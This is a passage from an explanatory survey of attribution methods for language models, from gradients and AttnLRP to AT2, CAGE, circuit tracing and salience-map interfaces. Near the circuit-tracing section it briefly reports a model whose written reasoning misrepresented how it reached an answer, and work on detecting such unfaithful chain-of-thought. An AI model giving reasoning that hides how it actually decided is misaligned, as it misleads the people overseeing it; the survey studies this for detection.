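The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. A token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. Completeness makes the scores easy to read as shares of a total, but the total can be right even when the division among tokens is misleading.

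A program approximates the integral by averaging over a number of steps, computing one gradient per step. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct value. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. For a translation system, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps. When the system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, the scores linked "und" mostly to "and" and "morgen" mostly to "morning".

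The user has to choose a baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of zeros, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledge that it is not a valid input. The points between the baseline and the actual input generally aren't valid either, since there is usually no word halfway between zero and the embedding of "cactus". A different baseline gives different scores, and Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that users ordinarily have no criterion for choosing one, because they have no correct map to compare against.

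Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight path by proving that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the straight path always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that results of this kind fix in advance the class of methods considered. Shapley values, which average over many paths, also treat such inputs equally, and they can give different scores. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole straight path. Shapley values give each input half, because changing either input alone from its baseline leaves the output at 0, and then changing the other raises it to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues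 call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

A newer method tries to catch what the slope misses by also measuring curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give each input token the score

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

M_i traces attention through the layers and accounts for the size of the values, which solves the problem with the comma in the earlier example. S_i estimates the curvature. I_i measures how much masking token i changes the model's next-token predictions, and β and γ set the balance between S_i and I_i.

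Curvature helps where the slope is zero at a single point, as at the top of a hill, but not on a plateau. In the example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the curvature at x = 2 is also zero. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the problem with a smooth function, log(1 + e^z), but when z is far below zero, both its slope and its curvature are nearly zero. In such cases the masking term has to detect the influence. That term needs a separate run for each token, so HETA loses much of the computational advantage of using gradients.

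### Passing a score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit of the output token and divides it among the last-layer numbers that produced it. It then divides each share among the numbers in the layer below, and so on down to the input tokens. Each division follows fixed rules, which are designed to keep the total the same at every layer.

For a step that adds up contributions, the rule is proportional. If unit i in the lower layer contributes z_ij to unit j above it, and R_j is the credit that has reached j, then

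$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If a unit received contributions of 6 and 2 and has 4 units of credit to pass on, 3 go to the first contributor and 1 to the second. Each contributor's share is its contribution divided by the total, and programs add a tiny number to that total to avoid dividing by zero.

An attention head in a transformer also multiplies each value by an attention weight, and the proportional rule does not cover products. An early transformer version of LRP treated the attention weights as constants and passed all the credit to the values. *AttnLRP*, a 2024 method by Achtibat and colleagues, gives half the credit to the value and half to the weight, then passes the weight's half back to the query and keys that determined the weight.

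Suppose a user asks for the shortest field goal in a match report. The number in the answer comes from the report, but the word "shortest" in the question may affect which number an attention head picks out. AttnLRP can give the word credit for that role in the head, while a method that credits only the values can't.

According to Arras and colleagues, AttnLRP does not conserve credit exactly, because it uses gradient × input as its rule for the step that turns comparisons into weights. They also show that a modified form of gradient × input can compute both versions, in about one backward pass per map.

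A weakness of the rules is that their scores can depend on the order in which a network does a calculation, even when the result is the same. In an example from You and colleagues, a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying either 2 by 3 first or 3 by 4 first. Splitting the credit in half at each multiplication gives different scores for the two orders. The table compares these scores with those from the other methods.

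| Method | Score of the 2 | Score of the 3 | Score of the 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (set the number to 0) | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient | 12 | 8 | 6 | 26 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Half-and-half rule, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Half-and-half rule, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

Most of the rows correctly describe some property of the calculation. Leave-one-out shows that setting any of the numbers to zero makes the result zero. The gradient is largest for the 2 because adding 1 to it raises the result by 12, more than adding 1 to either of the others. Integrated Gradients divides the 24 equally. The last two rows are harder to defend because they differ only because of the order of multiplication, which doesn't affect the output.

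It is less clear how much this matters for real language models, because You and colleagues confirmed the effect in small networks with a simplified form of attention. In standard attention, a nonlinear step separates the two multiplications, so a programmer can't simply reorder them. The researchers say only that the same problem may arise in that case.

### Why this word and not another

The methods so far explain a single score, usually the logit of the word the model wrote. For many words, the resulting map is not very informative. Yin and Neubig gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". The ordinary gradient map mostly highlighted "from". This is reasonable, since "from" requires a verb ending in "-ing" here, but it does not explain why the model produced "barking" rather than another such verb.

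Yin and Neubig therefore compare the word with an alternative, which they call a foil. They replace the score of the chosen word y_t with the difference between its score and that of the foil y_f:

$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big( q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x) \big), \qquad S^*(x_i) = g^*(x_i) \cdot x_i$$

When the foil is "crying", the map highlights "dog". When the foil is "walking", it highlights "stop", because people more often want to stop something unpleasant.

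With gradient × input, the contrastive map is the map for the chosen word minus the map for the foil, so whatever favours both words equally cancels out. If "from" scores 3.0 for "barking" and 2.9 for "crying", its contrastive score is only 0.1. In Nguyen's translation example, most of the credit for "noir" went to "Le chien est". A contrast with "blanc", another masculine adjective, should remove much of the grammatical credit and leave "black" with a larger share.

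If q is the logit, the difference has a direct meaning:

$$\text{logit}(y_t) - \text{logit}(y_f) = \log \frac{p(y_t)}{p(y_f)}$$

So the map explains how many times more probable the chosen word was than the foil. A difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pass this difference back through the network with AttnLRP to study mistakes on benchmarks. They use only pairs that differ by more than 1.

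The foil is hard to choose. Someone who thinks a date or a name is wrong often has an alternative in mind, and an interface could let them type it in. A whole sentence may have thousands of alternatives, each with its own map. Tan and colleagues require a foil that corrects the rest of the model's answer, and they found a suitable pair for only 17 to 41% of the failures on their four benchmarks.

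Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, go in the other direction and explain the model's prediction as a whole. Let y be the list of numbers in the final layer from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. They choose a direction v in which y could change, and measure how strongly each input token can push y in that direction:

$$\text{Influence}_i = \left\lVert v^{\top} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_2$$

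If v is the direction that raises one word's logit, this is a gradient norm much like the one above. If v is the direction in which a small push most changes the whole set of probabilities, the map shows which tokens shape the prediction in general. A third choice of v explains the prediction's confidence, meaning how strongly the probability concentrates on a few words.

The second choice suits cases where several continuations would be equally good. Liu and colleagues had a Llama model translate Dante. For "mondo" it gave a high probability to "world", and the map pointed to the Italian word. For a clause that means roughly "I pray thee to bring me to another's mind", the model spread its probability over several first words that would each begin a different phrasing. The map for the whole prediction pointed to the Italian phrase, whereas a map for one of those words would have explained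 an arbitrary choice. But the scores are always positive, so they can't show whether a token made a given word more or less likely.

### AT2: learning which attention heads to use

A map can also combine attention and gradients. Huang and Chan (2026) introduce one such method, Grad-ELLM, in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. It uses the gradient to identify which parts of an attention step's output raise the logit of the next token. A token scores high if it receives a lot of attention and its value vector adds to those parts. A comma that receives a lot of attention but carries almost no content therefore scores low. The method requires a new gradient for every token of the answer.

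AT2 ("Attribution with Attention") needs no gradients through the language model. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) observe that attention heads have different functions. Averaging attention across all heads, a common shortcut, worked well for some models in the ContextCite experiments and poorly for others. AT2 instead learns in advance how much to rely on each head.

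In the paper's main example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, is given a report of an American football match and asked how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. It correctly answers 21 yards and adds in a second sentence that he made three field goals, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. While the model writes that second sentence, attention head 4 in layer 19 puts high weights on "27", "21" and "25" in the report. Head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 put high weights on seemingly unrelated parts. The average over all heads is highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

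For each head h in layer ℓ, AT2 has one coefficient, θ_ℓh. The score of a source s is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where a_ℓh(s) is the attention that the head gives to all the tokens in s, averaged over the tokens of the target. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients.

In an example with two attention heads, the coefficients are 2.0 and 0.1. The first head gives 0.30 of its attention to sentence A and 0.02 to sentence B. The second gives 0.05 to A and 0.60 to B. Averaging the heads ranks B higher, by 0.31 to 0.175. AT2 weights each head's attention by its coefficient, so it ranks A higher, by 0.605 to 0.10.

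The coefficients come from removal experiments:

1. Collect about 2,000 prompts and let the model answer them.
2. For each prompt, measure the logit of the original answer, one sentence at a time, under 32 random ablations like those of ContextCite. An attention mask hides the removed sources from every head.
3. Use the current coefficients to score the sources, and add up the scores of those that remain after each ablation. The sum is AT2's prediction for that ablation.
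4. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured logits.

ContextCite fits a weight to each sentence of a document, so it needs new weights for every document. AT2 learns a coefficient for each attention head, and it can reuse these coefficients because the heads stay the same. For a new prompt, it only has to combine the attention weights from the model's ordinary run, without removing any part of the prompt.

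Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite uses for 2,000 answers at 32 runs each. AT2 therefore makes sense for a busy service, though less clearly for someone who wants to inspect a few documents. Each language model needs its own coefficients, but these seem to carry over well between tasks, since AT2 did about as well after training on general instructions as after training on the task at hand. It also worked with whole sentences as sources, although the training used single tokens. In removal tests, it did nearly as well as ContextCite-style fits with many ablations.

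Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 scores to filter the context for questions that require information from two passages hidden among several irrelevant ones. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and let the model answer again. The answers improved more than when they chose passages with a ContextCite-style fit using 32 ablations.

AT2's scores are still predictions, and some kinds of dependence are hard to predict from attention. AT2 counts only the attention that goes directly from the answer to a source. If the model first copies a fact from one sentence into the representation of a later one, and the answer draws on that representation, AT2 may credit the later sentence instead of the earlier one. If a document states a fact twice and the useful heads attend to only one copy, the other may score low.

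The scores also have no fixed unit. Training rewards correlation, which stays the same if all the scores for a prompt double, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that removing the source would change the logit by 0.6. In the cactus example, where ContextCite showed no source for the warning about root rot, AT2 would still rank the article's sentences, and one would come first. An interface would need some further check before it could show that the document contributed little.

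### Cost, access and the meaning of a score

| Method | Extra work for one answer | Access needed | What a score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One run per source | Token probabilities | Fall in log-probability when the source is gone |
| ContextCite | About 32 runs | Token probabilities | Average effect on the logit in prompts with about half the text removed |
| Raw attention | Almost none | Attention weights | How much a head draws on a position |
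| Gradient norm | One backward pass | The full model | Sensitivity to a tiny change |
| Gradient × input | One backward pass | The full model | Straight-line estimate of the effect of zeroing a token |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 backward passes, sometimes more | The full model | Share of the change from the baseline |
| AttnLRP | About one backward pass | The full model, with rules for each type of layer | Share of the logit under those rules |
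| AT2 | Less than one run, after 64,000 for training | Attention weights, or internal values from which to compute them | Predicted relative effect of removing the source |

The compute figures in the table are for a single target. AT2 can reuse the attention weights for other sentences of the same answer, much as ContextCite reuses its runs, but a gradient method needs a new backward pass for each target, so a separate map for every token of a 300-token answer takes 300 backward passes.

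The time a backward pass takes depends on the program. Liu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds for the backward pass and 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. In the AT2 experiments, the backward pass took several times as long as the forward pass. The models and hardware were different, and Liu and colleagues also left out the gradients for the model's own parameters, which are needed for training but not for attribution.

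Even using raw attention can require extra computation. Fast implementations never store the full table of weights, so AT2 has to recompute the ones it needs. On Llama-3.1-8B, it still took less than half the time of a single run of the model.

Access is often the stricter limit. Anyone who can download a model can use all of these methods on it, but they are unavailable to a customer who receives only text from a company's service. The company could compute an AT2 or gradient map itself and send the scores with the answer, but the customer could check them only by changing the prompt and comparing the answers.

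## Tracing influence through intermediate steps

A map of one sentence in a response can miss information that reached that sentence through the model's own earlier words, as with the age of the man born in 1990. This often happens with models that reason in writing before they answer. Given a word problem, such a model may copy a price from the question in its first line, multiply it by a quantity in the fourth and state the total in the tenth. The total then depends mostly on the model's earlier lines, so a map of direct influence can fail to mark the sentence in the question that gives the price.

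### Adding up every path

Walker and Ewetz's *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* introduces a method for this problem called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). It builds a network in which arrows run to each generated token from the prompt and from everything the model wrote before it:

1. Choose a base method, such as leave-one-out or Integrated Gradients, and score the direct effect of every earlier token on each generated token. The scores for one generated token form one row of a table.
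2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each row by its total, so that it sums to 1.
4. Multiply the shares along each path from the prompt to the target, and add up the paths.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, p1 and p2. The first generated token has attribution weights of 0.9 on p1 and 0.1 on p2. The second has weights of 0.1 on p1, 0.3 on p2 and 0.6 on the first generated token.

| Influence on the second generated token | p1 | p2 |
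|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Through the first generated token | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Total | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The prompt token with the most direct influence on the second token is p2, but p1 ranks first when influence is traced, because the second token depended mainly on the first, which had come almost entirely from p1. If a third token depended on each of the first two with a weight of 0.5, its total for p1 would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.77.

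For a long response, matrix algebra does the same sums in one step. Let A be the table of shares, with rows of zeros added for the prompt tokens. Then A² contains all the paths with one stop on the way, A³ those with two stops, and so on. Every arrow runs from an earlier token to a later one, so the paths eventually run out and the sum is finite:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

I is the identity matrix. The row of Y for a generated token gives its traced influence, and CAGE adds rows to explain several tokens at once. In practice, Walker and Ewetz work with sentences, averaging the token-to-token scores for each pair of sentences. With a removal method, filling the table takes only one run per deleted sentence, since that run gives the new probability of every sentence after it.

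In one test of CAGE, a model solved a word problem padded with irrelevant sentences and gave the answer in its ninth sentence. Every odd-numbered sentence of the prompt mattered. CAGE highlighted them all, while the map of direct influence missed the first and third. CAGE also covered more of the known relevant sentences on average and did better in removal tests.

The problem also arises for multi-turn agents, where an answer may depend on a tool's output from ten turns earlier through several intermediate messages. *Tokengeist* (2026) handles this by tracing each intermediate turn back through its own context. On the benchmark TauBench, this raised the share of known source turns found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two ways of scoring the links (AT2 and average attention). A scorer that only compares texts, without looking inside the model, improved from 39.8% to 76.5%.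 Most of the gain therefore seems to come from tracing turn by turn, whichever method scores the links. However, finding the known sources is weak evidence that a map shows what the model actually used, since comparing texts also finds about three quarters of them.

### What the totals assume

CAGE assumes that a sentence passes credit back to earlier sentences in fixed proportions, no matter what a later sentence used it for. Suppose a model's first line is "Step 1: a ticket costs 12 euros" and its next line begins "Step 2". The "2" depends on the "1", not on the price. CAGE would still pass part of the credit for the second line back to the prompt sentence that gave the price.

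One of Walker and Ewetz's examples is hard to interpret. They asked a model to list three facts out of five, and it listed the second, third and fifth. When they traced the last two items of the list, CAGE also gave credit to the second fact in the prompt, which the model had listed first. They take this as a sign that the model keeps track of what it has already listed to avoid repeating itself. They may be right, but the same credit would appear if the later items depended on the first item only for their format. A better test would be to delete the first item from the list and check whether the model becomes likely to write it again.

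Dropping negative scores also loses information. If a base method gives three sentences the scores 3, −2 and 1, CAGE turns them into 0.75, 0 and 0.25, so the sentence that made the target less likely looks irrelevant. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that such inhibitory effects can be valuable but discard them for a practical reason. When they kept negative scores in one example, signs flipped from step to step and the totals grew so large that only a sentence outside the target still showed up. They write that the maps are consistently less faithful if negative scores are allowed or if rows don't have to sum to 1, though for one of the two base methods they tested, removal scores were slightly better without the sum requirement.

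Because of that last requirement, a reader could not tell a strong dependence on the prompt from a negligible one. Even for a statement with no source in the prompt, such as the warning about root rot in the cactus example, CAGE would have to divide a total of 1 among the prompt's sentences, however small the original scores were.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs and the size of the effect. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with all the selected prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker, keeping the response fixed. It then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens, so that their positive and negative scores add up to the measured change. It works backwards through the network like a gradient method, but uses the slope between the two runs instead of the slope at one point. Like Integrated Gradients, it can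 therefore still assign credit to an input whose effect has levelled off.

When the network multiplies two quantities and both change, DeltaTrace credits each with its own change times the average of the other's old and new values. If an attention weight goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and a value from 1 to 5, their product rises from 0.2 to 3.0. The value is credited with 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and the weight with 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, for a total of 2.8. The shares always add up to the change in the product, but the split is a convention, and as with the half-and-half rule, it can depend on the order in which the network multiplies.

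Liang and colleagues mostly explain the whole response, including the reasoning. A prompt sentence that the model used only in its first note therefore still gets a score, because masking it makes that note less probable. However, the map does not show what the final answer in particular depended on.

### Linking an answer to the written reasoning

A user may also want to know which parts of the model's written reasoning the answer depends on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this thought attribution. The sources are sentences in the reasoning, and the target is all or part of the final response. They argue that this is useful because the response often condenses the reasoning heavily, so a reader who doubts one conclusion would otherwise have to search through pages of reasoning.

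They tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with questions about supplied passages and questions of opinion, such as how far governments should restrict gun ownership. AT2, with coefficients learned from law, logic and mathematics problems, again performed nearly as well as surrogate models fitted to many ablations. When the prompt contained a passage, they scored its sentences alongside the reasoning. This map shows whether the answer drew directly on the passage or on the reasoning, but it does not trace the reasoning back to the passage.

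Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score every step of the reasoning as well as the answer. Their method, AttriCoT, fits one linear formula for each output sentence y_t:

$$\log p(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, v_s + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, u_\tau$$

Here v_s is 1 if prompt sentence s is present and 0 if it is absent, and u_τ does the same for an earlier output sentence. AttriCoT averages the log-probability over the tokens of y_t so that long sentences do not dominate. By default it deletes one sentence at a time, which takes 50 runs for a 10-sentence prompt and a 40-sentence response.

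With only single deletions and no penalty on the weights, the formula fits exactly and its weights are leave-one-out scores. The method therefore has the same trouble with redundancy as leave-one-out. Written reasoning is often very repetitive, since a model may compute a result, check it and restate it before answering. Wei and colleagues also offer a version that doubles the number of runs by also deleting random pairs of sentences. But in the example above, it would try only 50 of the 1,225 possible pairs, so it would usually miss the two sentences that state the same result.

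All these methods examine the reasoning that the model happened to write. Wei and colleagues distinguish a step's local effect, within that fixed text, from its effect on what the model would write if it continued afresh from that point. Measuring the second effect requires generating many new continuations, which takes far more computation. Suppose someone changes the birth year in the document from 1990 to 1980. If the sentence "He was born in 1990" stays in the reasoning, the age probably stays at 34. If the model writes its reasoning again, it will probably write 1980 and then 44. A local map is suitable for checking how the steps in one particular answer fit together, but finding out whether a different document would have led to a different answer requires letting the model write again.

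### Steps that the model never writes

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A good map of the prompt could highlight "Dallas", "state" and "capital". But it might look the same whether the model first worked out that the state is Texas or had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The map can't highlight "Texas", because the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

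*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to look for such steps. Like CAGE, the method produces an attribution graph, but its graph connects parts of the model's internal computation, while CAGE's connects tokens.

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer normally contains a block of artificial neurons that processes the information at each position. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for these blocks, built from *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token on average.

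The substitute is imperfect. For one particular prompt, the researchers make it match the original model exactly by adding the missing amounts as "error nodes" and by copying the original attention weights as fixed numbers. The remaining links between features are then linear, and the link from feature s to feature t has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is how active the first feature is and w is the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 towards a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 1 to that feature.

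Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To decide which to show, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the link weights, scale each node's incoming weights to sum to 1, and add up all paths with the formula (I − A)⁻¹ − I. This is the same matrix as CAGE's Y, computed over features instead of tokens. Keeping only the most influential nodes cuts their number about tenfold and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand.

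In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the Dallas prompt. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". Dallas also links directly to Austin. The prompt map left open whether the model reasoned through Texas or recalled the answer from memory, and it seems to do both.

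### Checking the graphs by intervention

A graph describes the substitute model, so on its own it is a hypothesis about the original. To test this graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

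In the most persuasive test, researchers replaced the intermediate step. They identified features for California using a similar prompt about Oakland. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the answer must have depended on the internal representation of the state. Some other substitutions needed a stronger intervention, especially where the replacement was not a US state.

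The method guarantees some agreement between a graph and an intervention, and that agreement isn't evidence for the graph. The researchers hold the model's activity at the chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, where a match is not guaranteed.

In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's influence scores between pairs of features with the effects of removing the first feature of each pair, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also disturbed the original model and the substitute in the same way. The two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, which is a reason to trust a short link in a graph more than a long chain of links.

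The same technique can reveal when written reasoning misrepresents how a model reached its answer. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the model worked backwards from a target answer to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it. Thought attribution would probably link the final answer to that value, because the written answer follows from it, but the graph showed that the target answer had influenced the value. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds on this approach by tracing features for selected words of the reasoning and combining the results into graphs for whole sentences.

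### Gaps in the graphs, and attempts to fill them

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are successes. The Dallas example is therefore evidence that a hidden step can exist and that researchers can find it, but it gives little indication of how often the method would find one in an arbitrary answer.

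Holding the attention weights fixed leaves a large gap in the explanation. In one example, the model was asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865), and it chose B. The graph traced "B" to the letter in front of the correct option, but did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because that happened in the attention step.

Error nodes can also hide the steps researchers want to trace. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from. The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, which can matter to an explanation. For example, the model has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default and which familiar names switch off. Explaining why the model invents an answer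 requires knowing why those features were inactive. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

Later work has concentrated on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds this information to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces why each attention head attends where it does. The research group OpenMOSS has built substitutes for attention as well as for the neuron blocks. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, offers a new version of the Dallas graph that includes attention, made from the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a free program with which anyone with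 enough computing power can make graphs of this general kind for open models. The program has been tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Grouping and naming features by hand is slow, and *ADAG* (2026) automates both. It uses the model's own neurons, so no one has to train a set of features first. But a sensible name can still mislead. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model what colour grass is. Two active features both seemed to represent green, judging by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature actually represented the numerical codes for colours in software, and suppressing it did change the answer when the researchers asked for the code for green.

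Goel and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change the model's answer. They scored where Opus ranked the correct feature, from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 with example texts alone, and improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promoted and the later features it connected to. Someone who reads a label such as "green" in a graph still has to suppress the feature to find out whether the answer depended on it.

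## How interfaces turn scores into highlights

All these methods produce numbers, but most users see colours. The choice of how to colour the scores can change which sentence a user reads first.

Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, describe a display for people who write prompts. Sequence Salience runs inside the Learning Interpretability Tool, Google's open-source program for examining models, and works with open models such as Gemma and Llama 2. It gets from a click to a heatmap as follows:

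1. The user enters a prompt and the model writes a response. The user can also type in a different response, to see what in the prompt would favour it.
2. The user chooses a unit, such as the word, sentence or paragraph, and clicks on a piece of the response.
3. The program keeps all the text fixed and computes the gradient of the selected piece's log-probability for every earlier token.
4. It turns each gradient into one number, using either gradient × input or a gradient norm. This norm is the square root of the sum of squares, so the gradient of (0.5, 0.3) from the earlier example gives about 0.58 instead of 0.8.
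5. It adds up the token scores within each unit and colours the text, with darker shades for higher scores.

If the user edits the prompt, the model answers again and the user can draw a new map.

Selecting a whole sentence can hide effects that clicking each word separately would show. The interface computes the gradient of the sentence's total log-probability, so a prompt word that makes one word of the sentence more likely and another less likely may appear pale. The model's own earlier words also receive scores, and high scores on them can make the prompt look paler, as "Le chien est" did in Nguyen's translation example.

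### A copy-and-paste error

In one case study, a developer writes a prompt for recommending dishes, with three worked examples that each give a diner's tastes, a dish, a line of analysis and a recommendation. One diner dislikes onions, and the dish is onion soup. The analysis correctly mentions the cooked onions, but the recommendation is "You have to try it", which the developer had pasted in by mistake. The developer then asks about quiche Lorraine for someone who likes cheese and can't eat eggs. Gemma's output mentions that the quiche contains eggs, but says it's worth trying anyway.

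The developer switches to sentence-level highlighting and clicks on the recommendation. The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial, *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, describes the resulting map. The darkest highlight is on the instruction at the top of the prompt, followed by the analysis lines of the three examples, of which the onion soup's is the darkest. The mistake is in the line after the onion soup's analysis, so the developer found the right example from the map and the mistake by reading on.

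The developer changes the faulty recommendation to "Avoid" and runs the prompt again. In a Google coding exercise that uses the same example, Gemma now recommends "Avoid" because the dish contains eggs and cheese, "which you don't like". This explanation is still wrong about the cheese and presents a dietary restriction as a dislike. Adding two principles to the prompt, one on being clear about dietary restrictions, fixes both problems.

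The edit showed that the prompt was at fault. The Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial notes that the heatmap looked largely the same after the correction, although the recommendation had changed. When the developers moved the two principles from the top of the prompt to below the examples, the highlights changed dramatically but the recommendation hardly changed.

It is not certain why the successful edit worked. All three original examples recommended the dish, so the correction removed a contradiction and also gave the model its first example of advising against a dish. Leaving the mistake in place and adding a correct example that ends in "Avoid" would help separate the two explanations. Tenney and colleagues describe such maps as useful heuristics and acknowledge that most of the methods behind them do not causally predict what a model will do.

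### Adding up or averaging

A score for a sentence depends on how the program combines the scores of its tokens.

| | Token scores | Sum | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sentence B | 0.18, 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Sequence Salience adds, so it would colour A darker. An interface that averaged the same scores would colour B darker.

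Adding word scores to get a sentence score makes sense for a method like Integrated Gradients, whose scores are shares of a total, because the sum is the sentence's share. Averaging the scores shows where influence is most concentrated, but it can hide a single important word. If one word scores 0.60 and the other 19 words in its sentence score zero, the sentence's average is 0.03.

The case for adding is weaker with gradient norms. They are never negative, so each added word can only raise the total. Thirty words at 0.02 each add up to 0.60, more than the 0.50 from five words at 0.10 each. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments can look too important, partly because sums grow with length and partly because a long segment covers more of the screen. From informal use, they judge that this is not a major issue, since punctuation and words like "the" don't get high scores. This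 is not much reassurance, because adding would give short pieces low scores anyway.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group the words themselves, and scores each group by removing it as a whole. In the paper's example, a model advises against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare, because the customer won't eat raw meat. A map that scores whole sentences highlights the two that contain these facts. The user then puts phrases such as "signature and only dish" in their own groups, and the new map gives those phrases high scores.

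The tool's fidelity score, which measures how fast the prediction changes as the program removes or restores the top-ranked words, rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Smaller groups tend to score higher because the program can remove or restore an important phrase without the rest of its sentence. The rise therefore shows that the phrases affect the prediction more than the words around them do. It does not show that the model had reasoned correctly, which is what the user in the example concluded.

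### Positive and negative scores

According to the Learning Interpretability Tool's *Salience Maps for Text*, the tool shows scores that cannot be negative, such as gradient norms, in shades of purple. It shows signed scores on a scale from red for negative to green for positive, where a positive score means that removing the word should make the model less confident in its output. On a purple map, a word that made the output less likely can be as dark as one that made it more likely. In the quiche example, a dark purple highlight on "Can't eat eggs" could mean that the phrase made the recommendation less likely, which a user would hardly guess from the colour.

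Signed scores cause a different problem when a program combines them, because positive and negative scores can cancel. For example, a model might approve a loan application in which one sentence mentions both a steady income, scored +0.50, and two missed payments, scored −0.45. The scores sum to 0.05, so the sentence looks negligible. If the program adds absolute values instead, the total is 0.95 and the sentence may dominate the map.

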